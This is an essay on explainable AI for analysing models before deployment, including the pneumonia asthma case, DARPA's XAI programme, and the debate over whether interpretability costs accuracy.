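# Explainable AI before deployment: analysing model behaviour and the trade-off between explainability and performance

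## What it means to analyse a model before deployment

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a set of methods for making a learned model's behaviour understandable to people. The abbreviation spread with a research programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, started in 2017, though statisticians and computer scientists had worked on the problem long before. Public discussion mostly concerns people affected by a model's decisions, such as a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank's software rejected them. Developers and auditors also use explanations before a model goes into service, to learn what it has learned and where it will fail. Researchers disagree about whether making a model understandable reduces its performance. Some hold that understandable models predict less well than opaque ones. Others find the loss small, or think that a suitable method can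 explain an accurate model after it has been trained.

### The basic terms

In machine learning, a *model* is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. The description is a list of *features*, which for a hospital patient might be age, heart rate and blood test results. Developers choose a general form for the function with many adjustable numbers, and a *training* procedure sets those numbers so that the predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. A large enough model can fit these cases by memorising them, which doesn't help it predict new ones, so developers set some cases aside and never train on them. *Learning performance* is how well the model does its task on this *held-out test data*.

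Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the simplest measure of it. It misleads when one outcome is rare: if one patient in ten dies, a model that predicts survival for everybody is 90% accurate and worthless. Medical researchers often use the AUC instead (the "area under the curve", after the graph it comes from). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score *s* to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half:

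AUC = P( *s*(patient who died) > *s*(patient who survived) )

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every patient's predicted risk would not change it.

*Explainability* is how far a person can understand what a model does and why. The definition used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also requires the information to be reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. Reliability is the hardest of these to achieve, because an explanation can be easy to follow but wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is the usual term for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

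An *interpretable model* has a form that a person can read and check, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules. An *opaque model* is too large or tangled for that. The standard examples are deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, call this two-way division a fallacy. They point out that a linear formula or a tree with hundreds of variables is also hard to analyse, and say the difficulty can start with as few as ten parameters. They also worry that the word "transparent" leads people to assume a model is correct.

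The warning is sound, but ten looks too low for a model that a reader can understand piece by piece. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) calls a model modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of it independently of the rest. The pneumonia model that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* has 56 portions, most of them simple graphs, and a doctor can read them one at a time.

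Explanations differ in two further ways. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, and a *local* explanation covers one prediction. Explainability is *built in* when the model's own structure provides the explanation, and *post-hoc* when the explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. EASA pairs "a priori" with global and "post hoc" with local, but other combinations are possible. Following one patient's path through a decision tree gives a local explanation without a separate method, and a small tree trained to imitate a neural network on thousands of cases is a post-hoc explanation of the whole network.

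What a post-hoc method can do depends on the analyst's access to the model. With *black-box access*, the analyst can only feed the model inputs and record its outputs. *White-box access* also lets the analyst inspect the model's weights and internal activity.

### Questioning a model and justifying its outputs

Developers and pilots both want explanations of a model's behaviour, but in very different situations. A developer asking what a model has learned has weeks, technical training and a whole test set to work with, while a pilot asking why the cockpit display has just recommended a diversion has only seconds and one output.

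The European aviation regulator, EASA (2024), makes this distinction in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which separates "operational" explainability from "development & post-ops" explainability. Operational explainability serves people who use the system in their work, such as flight crew and air traffic controllers. It should help them trust the system appropriately, anticipate its behaviour and understand its actions. Development and post-ops explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. The needs EASA lists for them include finding the boundaries of the model, exposing undesirable bias in the data or the model, and identifying regions of the input space where the model performs badly.

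EASA classifies explainability more by who needs it than by when they need it. It groups accident investigators with developers because both want a very detailed view of the system's inner workings, even though investigators work long after release. The category therefore includes pre-deployment analysis but also covers work done after deployment.

The paper sets objectives in this category for a company seeking approval. The company should list everyone other than end users who needs explanations, and describe what each of them needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, detect bias that remains after training, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. The company should then document its methods. For networks that process images, EASA mentions two kinds of method. Pictures of the inputs that most strongly activate parts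 of the network describe the model itself, while saliency maps highlight the regions of one image that mattered for one output. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects research to change them.

EASA treats "learning assurance", the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process, as a prerequisite for explainability. It considers explainability impractical without the confidence in performance that this work provides, but concedes that the work may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network.

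No final version had replaced Issue 02 by September 2026. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a *Proposed* Issue 03 for comment until 12 August, extending the guidance to more techniques and to advanced automation. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference still listed it as proposed. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, the proposal keeps the split between two kinds of explainability and shortens their names to "development" and "operational" explainability. In parallel rulemaking, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements of that framework. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments on the specifications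 had closed in March, that the agency's responses were pending, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Biecek and Samek divide the research literature in a similar way, but argue more forcefully about the division. They borrow their labels from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. RED explanations are for people who train, debug and audit models. They can be complex, as long as they are faithful to the model and someone can act on them. BLUE explanations are for customers or patients, mostly while the model is in use, and have to be simple. Biecek and Samek accept that many applications mix the two, but complain that the whole field is held to BLUE expectations, so that reviewers demand studies with ordinary users even for debugging tools those users will never see. They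 support their claim of imbalance with a reading of recent, highly cited review papers, which is suggestive but well short of a systematic count.

One of their examples shows why the purpose of an explanation matters. Researchers often grade an explanation of a tumour detector by comparing the region it highlights with the outline a radiologist drew. A mismatch may mean that the explanation method is poor, but it may also mean that the method is correctly showing that the detector relies on the wrong part of the image. Such an explanation is of no use to someone who wants to reassure a patient, but it may be very valuable to someone deciding whether to release the detector.

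### The steps of an analysis

*Pre-deployment behaviour analysis* is the study of what a model has learned and how it will act across its intended uses, before anyone relies on its individual outputs. It starts with the intended uses because they determine what counts as a fault. The questions EASA suggests to aviation authorities are a good template for other fields too: what task does the system support, what decision may it influence, where are the boundaries of its domain, and what should it not be used for?

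The next step is to measure the model's performance, overall and then by subgroup. An average can almost completely hide poor performance on a small group. If a model is right on 60% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of the data, and on 95% of all other cases, its overall accuracy is still above 93%. Subgroups can be kinds of people, weather conditions, camera types or hospitals. EASA asks whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones. Some developers also add specially written test cases at this point.

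Scores show how often a model is right, but not why. The analyst therefore also describes what the model has learned, by reading it if it is interpretable and by using post-hoc methods if it is not, and compares the description with what people in the field know. The analyst looks for surprises, which may be discoveries, quirks in how the data were recorded, or *spurious cues*. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data but not for the reason that matters, so the cue may fail in use.

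An analyst who notices surprising behaviour needs to turn it into a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the model lowers its risk estimate when the record mentions asthma" rather than "the model is biased". One way to test this is to change only the asthma entry in real records and see whether the predictions change. If they do, the model uses that feature. Whether it should use the feature is a separate question, and answering it usually requires changing the data. The analyst can collect cases in which the usual link between the suspected cue and the outcome does not hold, or alter the training set, retrain the model and compare the results.

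The developers then decide whether to repair, restrict, reject or release the model. If they repair it, they need to measure it again, since a repair can break something else. If they restrict it to the conditions in which it works, they need a way to enforce the restriction, which is presumably why EASA wants systems to monitor whether their inputs stay within the declared boundaries.

### The pneumonia models

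The case researchers cite most readily for analysing a model before deployment dates from the mid-1990s, when a multi-institutional American project was evaluating machine learning on health care problems. One task was to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die. Caruana and colleagues write that the plan was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and also safer for people who do not need a hospital. The team hoped to take a model into a clinical trial.

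Neural networks were the most accurate models the team could train. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. On another dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02. The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

The reason came from a third kind of model, which learned readable rules but was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, remembers taking the rule to the project's doctors, who said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, so they usually admitted these patients at once,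 often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Because they arrived early and received aggressive treatment, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

The trouble lies in what the records can and cannot estimate. They support an estimate of

P( death | features, the care such patients usually received ),

whereas a decision about admission depends on

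P( death | features, no hospital care ).

In an invented example, 11% of all the patients die, 5% of asthmatics in intensive care die, and 20% of asthmatics would die if doctors sent them home. The records contain only the 5% figure. A model that gives asthmatics a 5% risk matches the records exactly, but a hospital that acted on it would send home the people in most danger.

This is also why no test score could have revealed the problem. Held-out patients come from the same hospitals and received the same care, so the asthmatics among them survived at the same high rate, and a model scores better by predicting it. Measuring performance by subgroup would not have helped either, because the model's predictions for asthmatics would have looked excellent. Correcting the asthma effect would, if anything, have made the score slightly worse. The test measures how well the model predicts outcomes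 under the care these patients received, and the hospital was about to change that care.

Caruana also concludes that whether the pattern is right or wrong depends on how the model is used. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care, so that it can set money aside, should use a model in which asthma lowers the risk. The same model is dangerous for deciding which patients to admit. People can find a fault of this kind only by comparing what the model has learned with its intended use.

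Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could find its weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive, or to zero. Nobody could read the networks that way. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks by retraining without the asthmatic patients, dropping the asthma feature, or recording every asthmatic in the training data as a death. The team rejected the networks because it could not tell what *else* they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, for example, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

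The team inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rules had. This is a strong inference, but the published accounts describe no direct check. Even in the 1990s, the team could have changed the asthma entry in some patients' records and observed the network's output, but only if they had already thought to test asthma. The networks were never used to treat patients, so the harm was hypothetical. *Interpretable machine learning* states that a hospital using such a model without interpreting it would have given asthmatics a lower priority for admission.

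Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They kept the original split of 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing, with 46 features per patient. This time they used a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up. They also used a version with ten extra terms for pairs of features.

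| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test set |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The whole range is less than 0.02, and the test set can contain only about 470 deaths, so the exact order of neighbours in the table should not carry much weight. The graphs were more informative for deciding whether to release the model. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He suspected that the risk was lower in each case because these patients reach care early and receive more of it. He believes that the old network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody had known because the rule learner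 happened not to produce rules about them. A readable model trained on the same data can therefore expose a misleading pattern, but failing to find others does not show that an opaque model has learned none.

Some of the graphs showed how the data had been recorded. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and when Caruana and colleagues looked into it, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Whoever compiled the data had entered zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured. A hospital that entered a true reading of 80 would therefore be giving the model a value absent from its training data. Scores on the held-out records could not have revealed this problem, because those records follow the same convention.

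Caruana and colleagues mention repairing the asthma effect by deleting the asthma term from the finished model, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term is different from removing the asthma feature before training, and Caruana later wrote that removing such variables from the data does not solve the problem. The likely reason is that wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features, and a model trained without the asthma feature can recover much of the pattern from them. He prefers to keep the variable during training, so that the effect is visible in its term, and then edit that term.

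*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes changing the data instead. It attributes the pattern to correlated variables, since asthmatics typically receive timely and aggressive therapy, and predicts that a model retrained with a feature for such therapy would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This could work if enough asthmatics went without the therapy for training to separate its effect from that of asthma. If nearly all of them received it, the estimated effect of asthma would depend on the model's assumptions rather than on patient data.

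*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician on the research team edited the same pneumonia model by hand, using a tool called GAM Changer. The physician smoothed out a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 81 and 87 and reset asthma so that asthmatics received an average risk. The paper calls the asthma edit conservative, because one could argue that their risk should be above average. The records contain too little data on asthmatics who went without prompt care to determine how far above.

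## The view that accuracy and explainability conflict

The pneumonia team of the 1990s chose a less accurate model because they could read it. Many researchers think that choosing an explainable model usually means losing some accuracy. Some argue that this loss is unavoidable, because requiring a readable model leaves developers with fewer models to choose from.

### Breiman's accuracy claim

The best-known early statement of the conflict is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman complained that nearly all his fellow statisticians assumed a formula for how nature produces the data and drew conclusions from it without checking how well it predicted. He preferred methods that treat nature's mechanism as unknown, and he judged them by their errors on new cases. But the most accurate methods were hard to understand. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler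 explanations are better.

Breiman's main evidence concerned decision trees, which he had helped to develop. A tree sorts cases by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, which people find easy to follow. Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted delays in criminal trials. One of its questions identified a district as slow, and on his way out he heard a judge remark that this was no surprise. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A *random forest* builds perhaps a hundred trees, each with some randomness, and combines their predictions by vote. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

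Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests on ten datasets, and the forests had a lower error on every one. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% in classifying breast tumours, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes.

Cynthia Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that the single trees all came from CART, Breiman's 1984 algorithm. CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and never searches for the best tree overall, so its failure to find an accurate small tree does not show that none exists. She also thinks Breiman counted only linear formulas and CART trees as simple, which leaves out additive models like the later pneumonia model. Both points are fair and limit what the comparison shows about interpretable models in general, but neither shows how much of the nine-point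 gap in letter recognition a better search would close.

Breiman still wanted people to understand their data, but he advised them to find the most accurate model first and then work out why it succeeds. One of his examples used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each patient. Logistic regression had an error of 17.4%, not much better than the 20.6% from predicting that every patient survives. A random forest had an error of 12.3%. Variables 7 and 11 looked important from the regression's coefficients, yet a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%. In the forest, variables 12 and 17 looked important, and a forest given either one alone had an error of 14.3%. Breiman wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," and concluded that a more accurate model is also a more reliable source of information about the disease.

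### DARPA's programme

Fifteen years later, DARPA built a research programme on the supposed conflict. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and explains it historically. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and failed in messy real conditions. The learned models that replaced them work better but are harder to explain. DARPA wanted new techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping learning performance high.

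The intended audience was mostly end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue. The call also gave an example closer to pre-deployment analysis, in which a test operator needs to understand a newly developed autonomous system before deciding how to use it on future missions.

The day after DARPA published the call, the programme's manager, David Gunning (2016), showed potential bidders a chart in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It plotted prediction accuracy on the vertical axis against explainability on the horizontal axis. Gunning placed deep learning at high accuracy and low explainability, and decision trees at the reverse. He marked the explainability axis "notional", and the points did not represent measurements. Gunning (2017) renamed the vertical axis "learning performance" in a programme update, also titled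 *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and kept the word "notional". Gunning and Aha (2019) made the claim a little more cautiously in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, writing that there "seems to be" an inherent tension. The chart reasonably illustrates what DARPA hoped to change, but it is not evidence that accuracy and explainability conflict.

DARPA proposed three strategies. *Deep explanation* modifies a deep network or its training so that the network learns features people can recognise, or produces explanations itself. One version trains a second network to explain the first network's answer in a sentence, for instance that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. *Interpretable models* replace the network with a more readable model, such as a Bayesian rule list, an ordered list of if-then rules learned from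 data. *Model induction* fits a simpler model that approximates a trained one, and needs only black-box access to the original. The company Charles River Analytics, for example, systematically added and removed concepts that users understand, and built a causal model of how each change affected the system's output.

The strategies differ in how much they put performance at risk. DARPA funded interpretable models while accepting that they might not perform as well as the best models. Model induction approximates the original model without changing it, so it cannot make the original less accurate, but the approximation may misdescribe it.

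Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory, the independent evaluator, drew up a framework for testing the systems on people. Users performed a task under four conditions: the new system with full explanations, the new system with partial explanations, the new system without explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. This design is sensible because it can separate two effects. Comparing the last two conditions shows how replacing the best opaque system with the new one affects users, while comparing the new system with and without explanations shows whether the explanations help. The evaluators planned to measure users' satisfaction, how well they understood and could predict the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

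*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021 by DARPA's Matt Turek, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

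Turek reported that explanation techniques can improve a model's performance. His example, Guided Zoom, starts with an ordinary image-recognition network. It compares the parts of the image behind each likely answer with the evidence the network relied on during training, and can then correct the first answer. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains come from adding an explanation method to an opaque network, so they don't measure how much accuracy a developer would lose by replacing that network with a readable model, which is the loss the chart depicts. Turek's slides also included that chart, still marked "notional".

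### The formal argument

The argument that a price is unavoidable needs no data. Let *F* be the full set of models a developer could use, and let *E* be the explainable ones among them. Write R(*h*) for the true error of a model *h*, meaning the probability that it gets a new case wrong, and R\*(*F*) for the lowest true error of any model in *F*. Then

R\*(*F*) ≤ R\*(*E*)

because every model in *E* is also in *F*. If the best model in *F* happens to be explainable, the two sides are equal. Otherwise the restriction may raise the lowest achievable error, and it can never reduce it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a 2026 paper, expresses the same idea as a loss of *expressivity*, the range of functions a type of model can approximate.

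Developers never get to pick the best model in a set, however. They have a limited number of training cases, and they pick the model that looks best on those. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out what follows from this. They reprinted DARPA's chart at the head of their paper and remarked that nobody had yet studied the statistical cost of interpretability formally. Their analysis splits the error of a trained model *ĥ* into two parts:

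R(*ĥ*) = R\*(set) + [ R(*ĥ*) − R\*(set) ]

The first part is the *approximation error*, the error of the best model in the set. The second is the *estimation error*, the extra error from choosing a different model in training. Restricting the set can only increase the approximation error, but it often reduces the estimation error because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training cases by luck.

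To see why, call the difference between a model's error on the training cases and its true error its *gap*. Training picks *ĥ* because its training error is at least as low as that of every other model in the set, including the truly best one, *h*\*. So *ĥ* can be worse than *h*\* only if the training data flattered *ĥ* or were unkind to *h*\*, and

R(*ĥ*) − R(*h*\*) ≤ gap(*ĥ*) + gap(*h*\*) ≤ 2 × (largest gap in the set)

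The largest gap shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of training cases and *d* is the *VC dimension*, a measure of the set's flexibility. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of cases for which, however the cases are labelled, some model in the set matches all the labels. A more flexible set therefore needs more data to reduce its estimation error to the same level.

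For example, suppose the best model in the full set has an error of 8% and the best explainable model has an error of 12%. Suppose also that, with 1,000 training cases, estimation adds 12 percentage points to the error in the full set and 3 in the explainable set, and that both additions halve each time the number of cases quadruples.

| Training cases | Error, full set | Error, explainable set |
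|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 + 12 = 20% | 12 + 3 = 15% |
| 4,000 | 8 + 6 = 14% | 12 + 1.5 = 13.5% |
| 16,000 | 8 + 3 = 11% | 12 + 0.75 = 12.75% |
| 64,000 | 8 + 1.5 = 9.5% | 12 + 0.375 ≈ 12.4% |

The restriction improves accuracy until the developer has about 5,000 cases and reduces it after that. With unlimited data, the explainable model would be less accurate by the full four points.

In Breiman's hepatitis data, restricting a model reduced its error. Logistic regression had an error of 17.4% with all 19 variables and 15.7% with variable 12 alone. The one-variable models are a subset of the 19-variable models, since setting the other 18 weights to zero produces them. The improvement amounts to fewer than three of the 155 patients, and Breiman chose the variable after a random forest had identified it in the same data, so the example illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it.

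A small dataset does not necessarily favour simple models. For the same 155 patients, the random forest used all 19 variables and still beat both regressions. Averaging many trees limits the estimation error without making the model readable. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks also often predict new cases well even when they have more adjustable parameters than training cases. The √(*d*/*m*) formula describes the worst model in a set, and a good training method may find a much better one.

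Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the restriction is also unlikely to help when the full set contains a nearly perfect model. The full set's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to *d*/*m* rather than its square root. Leaving out constants, a full set with *d* = 100 and 10,000 training cases would have an estimation error of about 1%. If the explainable set has *d* = 4 but contains no nearly perfect model, its estimation error still shrinks with the square root and is about 2%, and its approximation error is also higher.

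Requiring a readable model can also increase computing time, even if it doesn't reduce accuracy in principle. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three alternatives, such as "admit the patient if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". Finding such a rule from data is computationally infeasible in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. There is an efficient method if the developer accepts a long list of conditions instead, each requiring at least one of three things to be true. Every three-part rule can be rewritten in this longer form without changing its predictions, but with 20 yes-or-no features there are up to 64,000 conditions to choose from, and few people could make sense of the result. In practice, the extra computing time is often acceptable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that GOSDT, a method that searches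 for optimal sparse trees, produced much smaller trees than ordinary methods but took up to a hundred times as long. Rudin says that modern searches of this kind take seconds or minutes, even on large datasets.

### What the proof leaves to measurement

The inequality gives the direction of the effect but not its size. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Whether it contains one depends on the task. Rudin argues that when many different models perform almost equally well (the "Rashomon effect"), some of them are likely to be simple.

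The inequality also applies only when one set of models contains the other. It applies to linear formulas and neural networks because a linear formula is a neural network without hidden layers. Random-forest training cannot produce every additive model, so the inequality does not rule out an additive model being more accurate than a random forest, as one was by a small margin on the pneumonia data.

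Another assumption is that the data stay the same. Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But because the power company's engineers could follow the regression, they helped the team find errors in the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy. Someone who compares two models on a finished dataset will miss this benefit, as well as faults like the asthma pattern.

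Crook and colleagues make the best argument that explainability sometimes requires a large sacrifice in performance. They claim only that for *some* real-world tasks, better performance necessarily means less explainability. Their evidence is the history of image recognition and language processing. For decades researchers designed features by hand or derived simple ones automatically, and neither approach performed well enough. Deep networks succeeded by learning their own features from raw pixels and words. Crook and colleagues infer that these tasks depend on "hidden patterns", complicated combinations of inputs that simple models cannot capture. People recognise faces and understand sentences easily but can't describe how they do it in terms of pixels or word fragments, so human expertise doesn't help much with designing the features.

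Decades of failure do not prove that a readable model is impossible, so the word "necessarily" goes beyond the evidence. They are still a persuasive reason to expect a large approximation error in these fields. Rudin herself accepts that complex networks dominate vision and language. She attributes this to the absence of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, whereas two patients with identical records may have different outcomes. Breiman's results fit her distinction fairly well, with a wide gap on letters and a narrow one on diabetes.

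### Explainability on a single axis

DARPA's chart assumes that all types of model can be ranked from least to most explainable, but attempts to rank them have produced very different results. Breiman gave decision trees an A+, and DARPA placed them at the explainable end, yet *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a scoring scheme by Kruschel and colleagues that ranked them low. The paper calls objective measurement of interpretability "notoriously ambiguous".

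Different kinds of model are hard to rank by explainability, partly because several things make a model easy to understand. Crook and colleagues list its size, whether its internal parts correspond to anything people recognise, and how much its features interact. A linear formula with 200 variables is long but has no interactions, while a tree with five questions is short but consists entirely of interactions. Drawing on work by the philosopher Tim Räz, Grote and Buchholz similarly argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that people can read a linear model because its formula has a simple form, and a tree because it divides the cases into simple regions. Models within one family are much easier to rank, since most people would agree that a tree with five questions is more readable than one with 500.

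*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) offers a possible universal scale for interpretability. It uses a measure from algorithmic information theory, which defines a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it, and counts a function as interpretable if its complexity falls below a chosen threshold. This definition makes it possible to prove theorems, but program length is a poor guide to readability. A short program can scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output without running it. The additive pneumonia model is long but quite easy to read.

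A narrower scale works for one kind of design. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), which still starts from the tension between accuracy and interpretability, combines a small tree with an opaque model. The tree handles the simple cases and passes the complicated ones to the opaque model. Passing on more cases makes the combination more accurate but less interpretable, so the share of cases the tree handles is a natural measure of explainability. A developer looking for faults should use this measure with care, because the opaque model handles the hard cases, where faults may be most likely.

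Explainability also depends on the user. Breiman's biostatistician friends told him that doctors can interpret logistic regression, but not everyone can. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of public-policy settings in which Bell and colleagues found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than opaque ones, and found no direct trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Gunning and Aha themselves say that no automatic measure of a model's explainability is adequate, and that researchers have to test how far its explanations help people. The result of such a test depends on the user, the task and how the system presents its explanations, as well as on the model. A chart that gives each type of model a fixed position omits these other factors.

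This objection does not defeat the formal argument, which does not require explainability to be measured on a scale. Dziugaite and colleagues assume only that somebody can judge each model explainable or not for a given task and audience, without looking at the training data. They acknowledge that a yes-or-no judgement is a simplification and that people may disagree about it. Because the set *E* of explainable models depends on the audience, so does the loss of accuracy from requiring explainability. If developers can understand every model that patients can, the developers' set contains the patients' set, and the same inequality shows that the lowest achievable error is no higher for developers than for patients. Requiring explainability for analysis before release should therefore reduce accuracy no more than requiring it for explanations to the public, and may reduce it less.

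Dziugaite and colleagues also allow a looser standard, under which an opaque model counts as interpretable if a simple model closely approximates its predictions. This again enlarges the set of models that count as interpretable, perhaps enough to remove the loss of accuracy. But the developer then has to rely on the approximation being right about the cases that matter.

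## The view that interpretable models can match opaque ones

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) advises developers against relying on an approximation of an opaque model. She argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, they should build an interpretable model from the start, and that they will usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019. Rudin and her colleagues at Duke University have since worked on algorithms that find such models and on a theory of why accurate ones exist.

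### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her view is compatible with the formal argument for a conflict, which allows the loss of accuracy to be zero. Her claim is about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of past arrests. She writes that simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well on such data once someone has prepared the features carefully. She reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and lending. This is one researcher's experience, mostly in fields where the data come as tables.

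Her objection to explanations is partly logical. If an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, it would itself be a readable model with the same predictions, and nobody would need the original. An explanation used alongside the original must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones. This argument works against explanations that approximate the whole model, but it is weaker against partial ones. For example, the statement "the predicted risk falls when the asthma entry changes from no to yes" can be entirely true of a network without replacing it.

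Rudin also points out that an approximation can reproduce a model's outputs using different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond this correlation, but she cannot show this because the formula is secret.

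Some of her reasons are more practical. A judge who knows something that isn't in the database can't tell how much to adjust an opaque score for it. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). If an opaque model is paired with an explanation model, a developer who suspects a fault has to debug both.

Rudin suggests that governments could forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. The weaker rule seems more useful for pre-deployment analysis because it would make developers try interpretable models. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never attempt one.

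### The Rashomon set

Rudin's explanation of why simple models do so well builds on the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turn this into something measurable. Let *F* be a class of models, L(*f*) the loss of a model *f* on the training data (here, the share of cases it gets wrong), and *f̂* the model in *F* with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin θ,

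Rashomon set = { *f* in *F* : L(*f*) ≤ L(*f̂*) + θ }

If the best model is wrong on 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 31%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models in *F* that belong to the set.

A large set of accurate models is likely to include a simple one. A simplified calculation shows why, treating the simple models as a random sample of *F*. If a share *r* of the models in *F* are accurate and there are *N* simple models, the chance that none of the simple ones is accurate is roughly (1 − *r*)^*N*. With 100,000 simple models and an *r* of only 0.0053%, that chance is about 0.5%. With 1,000 simple models, *r* has to be a hundred times larger for the chance to be the same.

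Semenova and her co-authors acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample, and their measurements show that the calculation is far from real data. Among decision trees of depth seven, the ratios they call "large" were around 10^−37 or 10^−38 per cent. A random sample would need more than 10^39 simple models to include a good one reliably, so chance alone can't be the explanation.

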